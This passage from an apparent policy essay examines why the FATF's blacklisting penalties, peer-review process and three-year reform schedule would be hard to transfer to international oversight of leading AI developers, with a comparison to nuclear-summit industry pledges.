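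The FATF's penalty would also be difficult to reproduce for AI. Banks need accounts with foreign banks to make international payments, and FATF members control the main financial centres, so a warning from them is hard to ignore. AI developers depend on chips and cloud computing, which governments can restrict, and some need foreign customers. But the leading developers are in the United States and China, which have large home markets and would both have to accept the body that imposed the penalty. FATF members have not blacklisted Russia, so an AI body is unlikely to blacklist either country. Cutting off a developer's sales would also do little to limit the use of a model that anyone can download.

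There are few leading AI developers, so evaluating them should take less work than evaluating 200 financial systems. But secrecy is a difficulty, as with any inspection of AI companies. FATF reviewers spend much of their time on laws, court cases and supervisors' files, whereas peer review in AI could involve showing unreleased models to officials from competing countries.

Most of these developers are private companies, so a president cannot pledge their models as Ukraine's president could pledge uranium from state research institutes. The nuclear industry held its own summits alongside the leaders' summits and made its own promises, which are the closest nuclear parallel to the Seoul safety commitments. In a 2025 paper, Holgate describes the industry's promises as apparently forgotten.

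The FATF's schedule is also much too slow for AI. It gives a country three years to complete its reforms, which is reasonable for changing banking laws and training supervisors. If the tasks that AI agents can handle keep growing at the rate the UN panel reported, they will be about 35 to 500 times larger after three years, and when the evaluators return, companies will be selling systems that the original report did not cover.
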